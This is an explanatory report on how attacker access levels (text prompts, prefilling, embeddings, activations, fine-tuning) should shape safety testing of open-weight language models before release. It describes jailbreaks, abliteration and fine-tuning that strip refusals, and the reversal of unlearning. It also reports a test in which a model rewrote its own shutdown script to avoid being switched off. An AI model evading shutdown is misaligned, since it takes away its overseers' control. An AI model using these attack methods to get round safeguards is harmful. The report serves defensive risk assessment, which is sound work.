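# Matching attacker access levels to risk assessments for open-weight model releases

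## What an attacker can do with released weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers that training adjusts, and they encode nearly everything the model can do. Most of the best-known models run only on their developers' servers. Users send requests through a website or an API (an interface for other software) and receive answers, but the weights stay on the servers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but this is inexact because the developer usually keeps the training data and the code private.

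Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, concluded that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. It rated the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Open-weight models are also widely used. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count cited by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

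NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes what changes once a developer publishes a model's weights. Other people can customise the model, by training it on new data or merging it with other models, for far less than it costs to build one. They can also run it on their own machines, which lets a hospital or a bank keep its data in-house. The developer can no longer see what users do or cut off their access. Attackers gain the same ability to modify the model and run it unmonitored.

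### From words to output

When someone asks a model how to sharpen a kitchen knife, software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds to them based on the text so far. The vectors at these intermediate stages are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns them into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

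In symbols, with t for the tokens, E for the embedding table, h for the activations and W for the weights of a layer:

h₀ = E[t]

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + fₖ(hₖ₋₁; Wₖ), for each layer k

probabilities of the next token = softmax(U · h), with h taken after the last layer

Here f is the computation inside a layer, U is a final table of weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. An attacker controls t with text-only access, h₀ directly with embedding access, h at any layer with activation access, and E, W and U with fine-tuning access.

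An attacker with **text-only access** controls only the words the model receives. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests a strict version of this, in which the attacker submits one prompt, sees one reply, and cannot see the weights, the hidden instructions or the filters. The benchmark leaves out long conversations, in which real users can adapt to the model's replies. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that some methods of finding jailbreaks need the weights, because they calculate which change of wording would most shift the model's response. These jailbreaks still count as text-only attacks because they change only the model's input, even though finding them required downloading the weights.

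**Prefilling.** A chat model receives one continuous text, in which markers separate the user's turn from the model's. Whoever runs the model controls that text, so they can also write the start of the model's answer or reasoning. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, explains that the model then continues as if it had already agreed. Because the attacker doesn't edit weights or touch internal signals, Dombrowski and colleagues count prefilling among attacks on the input. But prefilling requires control over how the model runs, which a hosted service can withhold, so it falls between text-only and embedding access.

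**Embedding access.** A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens provides only 100,000 embeddings, but an attacker who supplies vectors directly can also use ones that no text produces. The search for an effective attack is also easier, because the attacker can adjust vectors in tiny steps instead of swapping whole tokens. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) groups embedding and activation attacks together as latent-space attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes its main distinction between latent-space attacks and fine-tuning. Neither embedding nor activation attacks need to alter the weights, which supports grouping them. However, an embedding attack changes only what enters the model, and every layer then runs as its developer built it, while an activation attack edits the signals inside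 the model. A safeguard might therefore withstand embedding attacks but fail against activation attacks, which only separate tests would reveal.

With **activation access**, an attacker reads or changes the model's internal signals while it runs. The best-known use is abliteration. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in language models depends heavily on one direction in the space of activations, and that the model declines when its signals point that way. Abliteration removes that direction, so the model loses most of its tendency to refuse but otherwise answers much as before. An attacker can make the change each time the model runs or write it permanently into the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues, who call the technique refusal ablation, found that the permanent version took fewer resources than fine-tuning and did less harm to the quality of ordinary answers. Abliteration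 fits better under activation access than under fine-tuning because it involves no training and finding the direction requires reading activations.

An attacker with **fine-tuning access** trains the released weights further on data of their choice. This can change whether the model complies with requests and teach it things it did not know. The result is an ordinary file that other people can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on common, innocuous datasets can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends harm. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models through an API, and attackers have abused that service, but the provider can inspect the data and close the account.

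| Access | What the attacker changes | Possible through an ordinary chat service? | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | The words | Yes | Unchanged |
| Prefilling | The words, including the start of the answer | Only if the provider allows it | Unchanged |
| Embedding | The input vectors | No | Unchanged |
| Activation | The internal signals | No | Unchanged, unless the attacker saves an abliteration |
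| Fine-tuning | The weights | No | Changed |

Anyone who has downloaded a model holds every row of this table at once and can combine them.

### An earlier scale of access

In policy debates, "access" has an older sense, which is how open a model is. Brammer (2023) set out a seven-level "gradient of access" in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, because the choice between "open" and "closed" seemed too crude. At Level 0 the model is fully closed, and at Level 1 the developer publishes a paper about it. Levels 2 and 3 let outsiders query the model through an API, with more insight into its workings at Level 3. At Level 4 approved or registered users can download the model, at Level 5 anyone can, and at Level 6 the developer releases every component. Brammer rated each level against six kinds of risk, relying on a working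 group's judgement where research was lacking, and found that the risk of malicious use rises with access.

That gradient ranks ways of releasing a model, while the ranking of text, embeddings, activations and weights describes what an attacker manipulates after the release. Anyone who holds the weights can manipulate all four, whether they got the file from a gated page or a public one. A developer who has settled on a public download can learn from the gradient that the risk is high, but not which tests to run.

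An attacker who has a model's weights also needs the hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes having the weights from being able to use them, and gives hardware costs. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally, even in compressed form, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, or about $200,000 of chips. Renting machines is often easier, and small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 run on a personal computer.

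### Which safeguards come with the download

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights so that it declines harmful requests. The released weights include these adjustments, but someone who downloads them can modify the weights to undo the training.

Hosted safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and account controls on the provider's servers, are not included with released weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off. Tse and colleagues still see some use in such add-ons against accidents and people with little skill.

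Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data before the weights exist. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They scanned every document in the training set for a list of suspect terms, and more than nine in ten contained too few to need a closer look. In one version, a trained text classifier then judged the flagged documents in the last phase of training, so that harmless biology could stay in. A stricter version removed everything flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. Attackers who download the weights have a harder time undoing this safeguard than the others, because the model never learned the filtered material. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works for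 whole fields of science but much less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity, and that one attempt at it, on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, was ineffective. It is still unclear whether filtering could separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since both draw on largely the same knowledge.

Developers can pursue the same goal at lower cost through unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. The developer trains the finished model on two sets of text at once to disrupt its handling of dangerous material while preserving everything else. The change remains in the weights when they are released, but it tends not to last. Che and colleagues report that they could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning, which suggests that much of the knowledge was never removed.

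### A model that refuses and a model that does not know

A model that refuses to answer and a model that doesn't know the answer can look alike from outside, since neither gives the attacker anything useful. A model that refuses has the answer in its weights but has learned to withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes such learned behavior as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. An attacker who removes this behavior, at any access level, gets the answer. If the model doesn't know the answer, the same attack makes it reply, but the reply is wrong or empty, and the attacker has to get the missing knowledge elsewhere.

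An unlearned model fails tests of the targeted subject, as a model that never learned it would, but recovers the knowledge after a little retraining, sometimes on unrelated text. A tester who uses only text access will mistake the unlearned model for one that never had the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone placed it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering is therefore less of an obstacle to an attacker who already has the right textbook. None of the defences they tried, including filtering, withstood fine-tuning combined with documents supplied in the prompt.

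### Measuring the difference

The basic measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is usually another language model, and a lenient one may count a fluent but useless answer as a success. The compliance gap is the difference in attack success rate between two access levels, on the same model and requests. The capability gap is the difference between two access levels in how well the model performs dangerous tasks once it complies.

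In a hypothetical example, a model fulfils 30 of 200 harmful requests (15%) under text-only access and 180 (90%) after fine-tuning, so the compliance gap is 75 percentage points. On 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about the knowledge behind those requests, it gets 60 right before fine-tuning and 64 after, so the capability gap is 4 points. Fine-tuning has made the model much more compliant but hardly more capable. Models seldom refuse such questions, because the questions look harmless in themselves. As a further precaution, Dombrowski and colleagues record which option the model rates most probable, so they have an answer to score even if the model refuses.

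They also multiply compliance by capability to get "effective dangerous capabilities", and define the "safety gap" as the change in that product when the safeguards are removed. For the invented model, the product rises from 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09 to 0.90 × 0.64 = 0.58, a gap of 0.49. A single figure makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't show which measure changed, and correct guesses inflate it. If a second model complied exactly as often but knew nothing of the subject, and scored 25 out of 100 by chance both times, its product would still rise from 0.04 to 0.23. Reporting the two measures separately would show that only compliance had changed.

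### Why a release cannot be recalled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to switch. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) likewise says that no one can ensure that existing copies of an open-weight model receive safety updates.

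Removing the file from the main websites does not help much. NTIA cites Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Restricting who may download the weights can also fail. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week the weights were circulating online. NTIA acknowledges that legal takedown requests may have some effect on the largest models, which tend to run in commercial data centres. Altered copies spread the same way as originals. One skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result, and Tse and colleagues note that ordinary users then need only download it.

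None of this shows that a given release is dangerous. NTIA judges releases by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is already possible with closed models, open weights already in circulation, and other technologies such as search engines. NTIA adds that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also acknowledges that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so proof that a model's weights should have stayed private may come only after they are public.

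## Deciding which attackers to test for

Nobody can recall released weights, so a developer has to choose before the release which attackers to imitate in testing. A tester can rank attackers by what their access permits, by their money and computing power, by their skill, or by whether they can pass the result on to others. These rankings put attackers in different orders. Fine-tuning gives an attacker the most power over a model, but a short fine-tuning run can take less computing power than an automated search for a jailbreak, and a person with no technical training can use a model that someone else has fine-tuned.

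Companies rarely specify which attacker they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the attacker descriptions in twelve AI developers' published safety frameworks. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other companies mentioned only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Nvidia and Cohere described no attacker at all. Zhang argues that nobody can compare two tests that assume different attackers, because each measures the added risk from a different starting point.

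### What each level of access permits

Text, embeddings and activations are nested. Any text an attacker types becomes a list of embeddings, so someone who supplies embeddings directly can reproduce every text attack by supplying the same vectors. Those vectors are also the activations that enter the first layer. Someone who can set activations anywhere, including at that point, can therefore reproduce every embedding attack. Prefilling fits between text-only and embedding access, because a prefilled answer consists of ordinary tokens. If B stands for the success rate of the best possible attack at a level, on the same model and requests, then:

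B(text-only) ≤ B(prefilling) ≤ B(embedding) ≤ B(activation)

A toy model shows how each step up in access can help an attacker. Every token's embedding is 1, 2 or 4, and the model stops refusing when its input is between 2.5 and 3.5. No text produces such an input, but an attacker with embedding access can enter 3. If the model instead stops refusing only when its first layer outputs a number above 10, and that layer never outputs more than 8, then no embedding works, but an attacker with activation access can set the output to 11.

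The same order appears in research with no hostile purpose. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) describes a way to adapt a model to a task by training a few extra vectors without changing the weights. The method did much worse when the trained vectors were used only as input embeddings than when they could also act on later layers. Written prompts rank lower still, because they limit the engineer to the embeddings of real words.

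The comparison must restrict the attacker, because one who controls the last layer's activations could dictate the answer word by word. That would count as a success even though none of the answer came from the model. Che and colleagues avoided this by requiring attacks to work on any prompt, so that a higher score reflected knowledge stored in the model.

The step from activations to weights is only approximate. Suppose an attacker adds the same vector v to the activations of layer k every time the model runs:

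h′ₖ = hₖ + v

An attacker who always adds the same vector v at a layer can save this edit in the model file by storing v among the layer's weights. Abliteration can be made permanent for a similar reason, since it removes the same direction whatever the prompt. But an attacker can also calculate a new vector v(t) for each prompt, which no single stored vector can reproduce. Fine-tuning might teach the model to approximate v(t), but only as far as the model's layers can express it and training finds it.

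Unlike the other access levels, fine-tuning can also add capabilities that the model's weights lack. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a paper on teaching models new skills, reports that trained input vectors can succeed only on tasks fairly close to those in the model's original training, because the weights must already contain what the task requires.

The ranking above is of attacks, not the people who carry them out. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use every kind of access, and is never worse off than someone limited to activations, because they can leave the weights unchanged. People with the same download differ in budget and skill.

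### Why a measured rate can fall as access rises

No tester can be sure of having found the best possible attack. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token texts, far more than the number of particles in the known universe. A test therefore finds only a lower bound. If M is the highest success rate measured at some level, then M ≤ B at that level, and the size of the gap is unknown. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the related point that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system that the examiner sees only from outside.

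Measured success rates can fall short of what the best possible attack would achieve by a different amount at each access level, so ranking the levels by measured rate may not give the same order as ranking them by best possible attack. Che and colleagues ran five text attacks and six tampering attacks, which alter activations or weights, on versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. They scored the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. The original model, with no knowledge removed, got 70% right. The best text attack raised its score to 75%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%.

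The ability to tamper with the model did not make the attacker weaker, because anyone who could tamper with it could also have used the text attack and got 75%. The original model had little hidden knowledge for either attack to recover, so the small difference probably reflects how well each search went. The results were very different for models that had gone through unlearning. On the version that best balanced forgetting and general ability, the best text attack reached 28% and the best tampering attack reached 66%.

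As expected, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models. The researchers then tried a text attack that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had kept from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65. So fine-tuning is a good but imperfect guide to what an unfamiliar jailbreak might achieve, at least for variants of this one small model.

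A tester can correct for much of this by reporting, for each level, the highest rate found at that level or any lower one. The tampering figure for the original Llama model would then be 75%. This correction is legitimate because an attacker at a higher level can also use the attacks available at lower levels. It does not account for the difference between the best attack anyone tried and the best attack that exists.

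### Money and computing

Ranking attacks by cost shows who can afford them, and the order differs from a ranking by access. Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks needed less computation than the leading text attacks, which search through many wordings. NTIA's *Public Safety* cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving its performance. Casper and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning attack of thousands of steps could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so even a model that withstands one may add little to an attacker's costs.

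Zhang gives much higher figures for more ambitious work. On a five-tier scale of attackers' budgets, a dedicated set of machines for fine-tuning falls between $50,000 and $1 million, and large-scale malicious fine-tuning between $1 million and $10 million. The figures differ so much because the attackers have different aims. Making a model comply takes only a small sum, but trying to make it better at dangerous tasks costs more because it can require specialist data and long training runs.

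Zhang based the tiers on what real attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on its programme. If future attackers have similar budgets, almost all could afford to remove a small model's refusals, but very few could pay for a large training project.

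Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, so they expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Budget also matters for attackers who don't work with the weights directly. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when they could generate more text. Earlier tests that allowed only a little text had therefore underestimated what a patient attacker could achieve.

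### Skill

A ranking by skill indicates how many people could carry out an attack. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers use public fine-tuning and model-editing tools on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it that lets it act on its own.
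- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing comparable to the developer's.

Zhang uses a five-step scale of technical skill and places anyone who changes weights on the fourth step, "Expert", above people who build complex software around a model. That now looks too high, at least for abliteration. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, reports that the work required knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free tool reduced it to one command. People published about 89 such models a month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people or groups publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

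Other changes, such as new models to modify, may explain part of that increase. But the tool accounted for more than half of new uncensored models in early 2026, so its effect was probably large. Skill rankings go out of date whenever someone automates a difficult step, and a developer cannot adjust a release afterwards. It is safer to assume that attacks that now need an expert will soon need only a competent user.

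Technical skill is also different from knowledge of the subject, and Zhang ranks the two separately, along with organisation, equipment, money and time. A programmer who strips a model's refusals may be unable to tell a correct laboratory procedure from a wrong one, so the model has to supply most of the expertise. A trained virologist may know nothing about activations but could judge every answer, and may need only a few missing details. A test with expert users and a test with novices therefore measure different risks, even on the same modified model.

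### What happens when someone shares a modified copy

The skill ranking assumes that each attacker does the work personally, which is unnecessary once someone has uploaded a modified model.

Between January 2024 and March 2026, a survey by 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware. Only 24% of the people who made the originals also redistributed models. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, and at least one of them did so partly in response to user requests. If Hugging Face removes an original, copies remain under other accounts and on other sites.

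Other counts are of similar size, although their definitions differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, identified 11,598 on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few very popular models raise that average. The number of users is certainly much smaller than the number of downloads, because one person or automated system can download a file many times. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Casper said that a search for two common labels found about 7,000 such models.

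Downloading a model that someone else has altered is also common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced downloads on Hugging Face and found that 21% went to fine-tuned models and 7% to models that had been changed two or more times. Most of these changes have nothing to do with safeguards, but an unskilled user who wants an uncensored model can get one through the same websites and software as any other model.

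10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could be used for either legitimate or harmful purposes. The number of new applications started to rise in mid-2025, around when these models became easier to install and before the one-command tool existed. Ease of installation therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

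A shared file does not give users the hardware to run it or the subject knowledge to check its answers. In the survey, 41% of the entries were small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which suit a home computer. Paid services also reduce the hardware obstacle, and one company in the survey rents out an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens. An activation attack that calculates a new vector for each prompt cannot be shared as altered weights, although its author could share the software.

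An attacker's motives also affect how widely a modified model spreads. Hobbyists who strip refusals often want other people to use the result. A criminal group or state that has spent millions on making a model better at hacking has good reason to keep it private. A tester should therefore assume that a version that doesn't refuse requests will reach everyone, and that a few well-funded groups might have a version with greater dangerous capability.

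### The strongest attacker or every level

A developer with limited time might test only the strongest attacker, reasoning that a model that is safe against that attacker is safe against all others. Engineers use the same reasoning when they design a building to bear several times its expected load, and Che and colleagues propose it for language models. For open-weight models, this means testing by people who can modify the model.

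Casper and colleagues consider tampering tests necessary for judging an open-weight model's real risks. They examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found such tests reported for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The other developers may have run tests without publishing them. If evaluators do not routinely tamper with models, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in ordinary tests and fail soon after release.

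The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists training-data filtering and full-access audits, in which outside examiners can inspect and modify the model, among the most important techniques for managing these risks. The institute calls worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. Its assessment of the techniques is its technical staff's best guess.

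Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain that examiners who can only query a model can use standard test questions, handwritten attacks and some automated searches, but cannot calculate how each part of an input affects the answer, edit activations or fine-tune the model. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

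The same paper recommends giving auditors information that attackers usually lack, including the developer's code, training data and internal test results. Finding settings that work for fine-tuning can take weeks or months, and an auditor who starts from the developer's settings saves much of that time. This helps make up for the short length of an audit, since attackers can work on a released model for years.

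Auditors with this much access could leak the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or having them work on site under confidentiality agreements. A leak matters even if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the audit might persuade the developer not to publish, and an earlier leak would make that decision useless.

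Simpler tests also have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that querying a system works for any type of model, carries fewer security risks and shows how the system would behave in practice. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Query access may often be enough for a hosted model, whose users can only send queries. But how an open-weight model behaves in practice also depends on what people do to it after downloading it.

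A more serious objection is that exhaustive tampering tests would, according to Casper and colleagues, take a prohibitive amount of computing. Even one standard kind of fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and training method, and researchers do not yet know which variations they can safely skip. Testers have to try many of them because an attacker needs only one that works. Hossain and colleagues built shared software for tampering tests and used it to run nine attacks on 21 models, but no existing toolkit covers every known way to alter a model.

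A small, varied selection of attacks might reveal most of what a full set would. When Che and colleagues compared 11 attacks across their 65 models, three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in success, so many of the attacks gave overlapping information. Because all the models came from one original, the right selection for another model could differ.

Critics can also object that worst-case tests overstate ordinary misuse. NTIA observes that hackers may see no reason to spend time and money adapting AI models when their existing tools work. It also says that how an attacker's expertise changes the added risk is unclear. A test that assumes a skilled, determined attacker does not measure the protection that removable filters give against accidents and unskilled users.

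This objection is much stronger for expensive attacks than for cheap ones. Few people will ever come across a model that a wealthy group has secretly trained for weapons research, so testing for that attack reveals little about everyday misuse. The result may still matter for the release decision, since one such group could do great harm. By contrast, thousands of models with their refusals removed are already online. Using them takes neither skill nor determination, so for a small model, a version without refusals is part of ordinary use.

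Testing every access level is the better policy, with most of the effort devoted to full access. If fine-tuning produces a dangerous model, the developer knows what a capable attacker can achieve, even if tests with text prompts were reassuring. A fine-tuning test that finds nothing alarming is less informative because it may have missed the best attack. Some safeguards resist fine-tuning but fail against less demanding methods. Che and colleagues found support for mixing methods, as adding tampering attacks to text attacks improved their predictions of a model's worst result under text attacks, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

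Tests at the lower levels also show how many people could cause harm. Two models might be equally dangerous after fine-tuning, but one might also answer harmful requests without it if the user simply rewords them. More people could misuse that model from the day it is released, before anyone has uploaded a modified copy.

### Attacker profiles

The table sets out a testing plan based on these rankings. It uses the four groups that Tse and colleagues describe and adds people who download a modified copy, because they benefit from changes they lack the skills to make themselves. The budgets follow Zhang's tiers, but matching them to the groups is a judgement, and the cost of running a very large model could move an attacker up a row. Every attacker who holds the weights could use any kind of access, so the second column lists only what each is likely to use.

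| Attacker | Access likely to be used | Skill | Budget | Can others reuse the result? | Test required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Text-only | Can follow instructions and copy a published jailbreak | Under $1,000 | Yes, by copying the wording | Text attacks on the model without hosted safeguards |
| User of a modified copy | Text-only, on weights that someone else has altered | Can install a model or use a paid service | Under $1,000 for small models | Yes, the copy is already public | Harmful requests and dangerous tasks on a version without refusals, with novice users |
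| Skilled developer | Prefilling, embedding, activation and short fine-tuning | Can use public tools for running and editing models | Up to $50,000 | Yes, by uploading altered weights | Separate tests at each level, including abliteration and low-cost fine-tuning |
| Professional team | All levels in combination, with search and other software tools | Can retrain a whole model and build systems around it | $50,000 to $1 million | Yes, but the team may sell it or keep it private | Longer fine-tuning, followed by dangerous tasks with tools and documents available |
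| Well-resourced actor | All levels, with private data and large-scale training | Comparable to the developer's own staff | Over $1 million | Yes, but secrecy is more likely | Fine-tuning aimed at raising dangerous capability, with subject experts judging the results |

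## Testing text-only access, with and without the provider's filters

Typing requests into a downloaded model is the most limited way to use its weights. Someone who does only this still faces fewer obstacles than a customer of the hosted service, because the provider's filters and account bans don't apply. To measure the difference, a tester sends the same harmful requests to the hosted service and to a downloaded copy running on the tester's own servers with no added filters.

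### Running the comparison

The tester starts with a list of harmful requests in each area of concern, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a list of harmless requests on the same subjects. The tester needs the harmless list to detect false refusals, such as turning away a nurse who asks about poisoning, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful list.

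Testers send each harmful request to both versions of the model, first directly and then with jailbreaks. CAISI tries 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reports the most effective. With that many attempts, the best jailbreak may score highest partly by luck. CAISI avoided this problem in a related test of attacks that hijack a model through text hidden in emails or documents. It chose the best attack using one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. The same precaution is appropriate when testing harmful requests.

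Both sides of the comparison need the same model version, settings and system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, it ran the compressed version that Z.ai appeared to offer users, with Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check the installation. Without such a check, a tester could mistake a badly installed model for a safe one.

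The tester scores all answers with the same judge and records whether the model refused or a filter blocked the exchange. The results for an invented model, with one attempt per request, might look like this:

| | Hosted service | Bare weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled when asked directly | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Harmful requests fulfilled with the best jailbreak | 20 of 200 (10%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
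| Harmless requests refused or blocked | 30 of 200 (15%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |

The filters stopped 110 of the 130 harmful answers that the jailbreak obtained, at the price of 18 more false refusals.

### Why the hosted score cannot stand for the download

If the filters are the only difference between the two sides, and c is the share of harmful answers that they catch, then:

hosted success rate = bare success rate × (1 − c)

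For the invented model, c is about 0.85, so the hosted rate is 65% × 0.15, or roughly 10%. Since c cannot be negative, the bare weights are at least as easy to misuse as the hosted service. A high hosted rate therefore implies a high rate for the downloaded weights, but a low hosted rate doesn't imply a low one, because it could come from a model that refuses well or from a compliant model behind good filters.

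Some testers already avoid the hosted service for this reason. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1 so that filters on DeepSeek's API would not distort its results. CAISI warns that tests run through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's APIs could produce different results from its own, especially on safeguards. DeepSeek now promises to test models without server-side filters before releasing their weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

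Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) provides the best public measurement of what filters contribute. Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, tested the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's flagship model with and without guardrails, its term for such added protections. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but had no part in designing the tests or approving the findings. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the assessment included 36 evaluations, seven of which measured resistance to attacks.

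One of Concordia's tests examined the model's own behaviour rather than its answers to harmful requests. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the model worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off once a task was done. The model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. By the formula above, the guardrails prevented 70% of the rewrites, so a tester who saw only the guarded service would have reported less than a third of the unguarded rate.

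The strength of the evidence for this gap depends on the number of cases, which Concordia's public summary does not give. With 25 cases on each side, the figures would mean 10 rewrites against 3, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. With 100 on each side, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Many runs also contained signs that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Faisal puts the share at 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs, and Concordia advises caution in interpreting these results.

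The jailbreak results show the same pattern. When attackers adapted their wording to the model's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the risk area. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia ran its tests through an API, so its results without guardrails apply to the downloadable model only if the API served that same model.

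### When direct requests fail and jailbreaks succeed

A model can refuse every direct request and still offer almost no resistance. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined an earlier version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research group FAR.AI. Their requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused all of them when asked directly. Three attacks then succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area:

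| Attack | What the attacker controlled | Attacker's time | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for an older DeepSeek model | The user's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | The user's message and the system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilling | Both of these and the start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The text-only jailbreak needed the least access, was the quickest and did best. Someone had posted it on social media as a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. Prefilling could not improve on the text-only rate of 100%, so the result does not show which method is stronger in general.

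Struppek and colleagues ran the attacks through DeepSeek's official API rather than on downloaded weights. This matters little when the success rate is high, because whatever protections the API had did not stop the attacks, and anyone with the weights can send the same text. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its normal performance in biology, chemistry and coding.

FAR.AI's post does not give the number of requests or identify the judge. If 99.6% is a simple share of all answers, there were at least 223 answers, which is enough to rule out a fluke. Not knowing the judge is a bigger problem, because readers cannot tell how much help an answer had to give to count as a success.

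### When the wording of a request decides the answer

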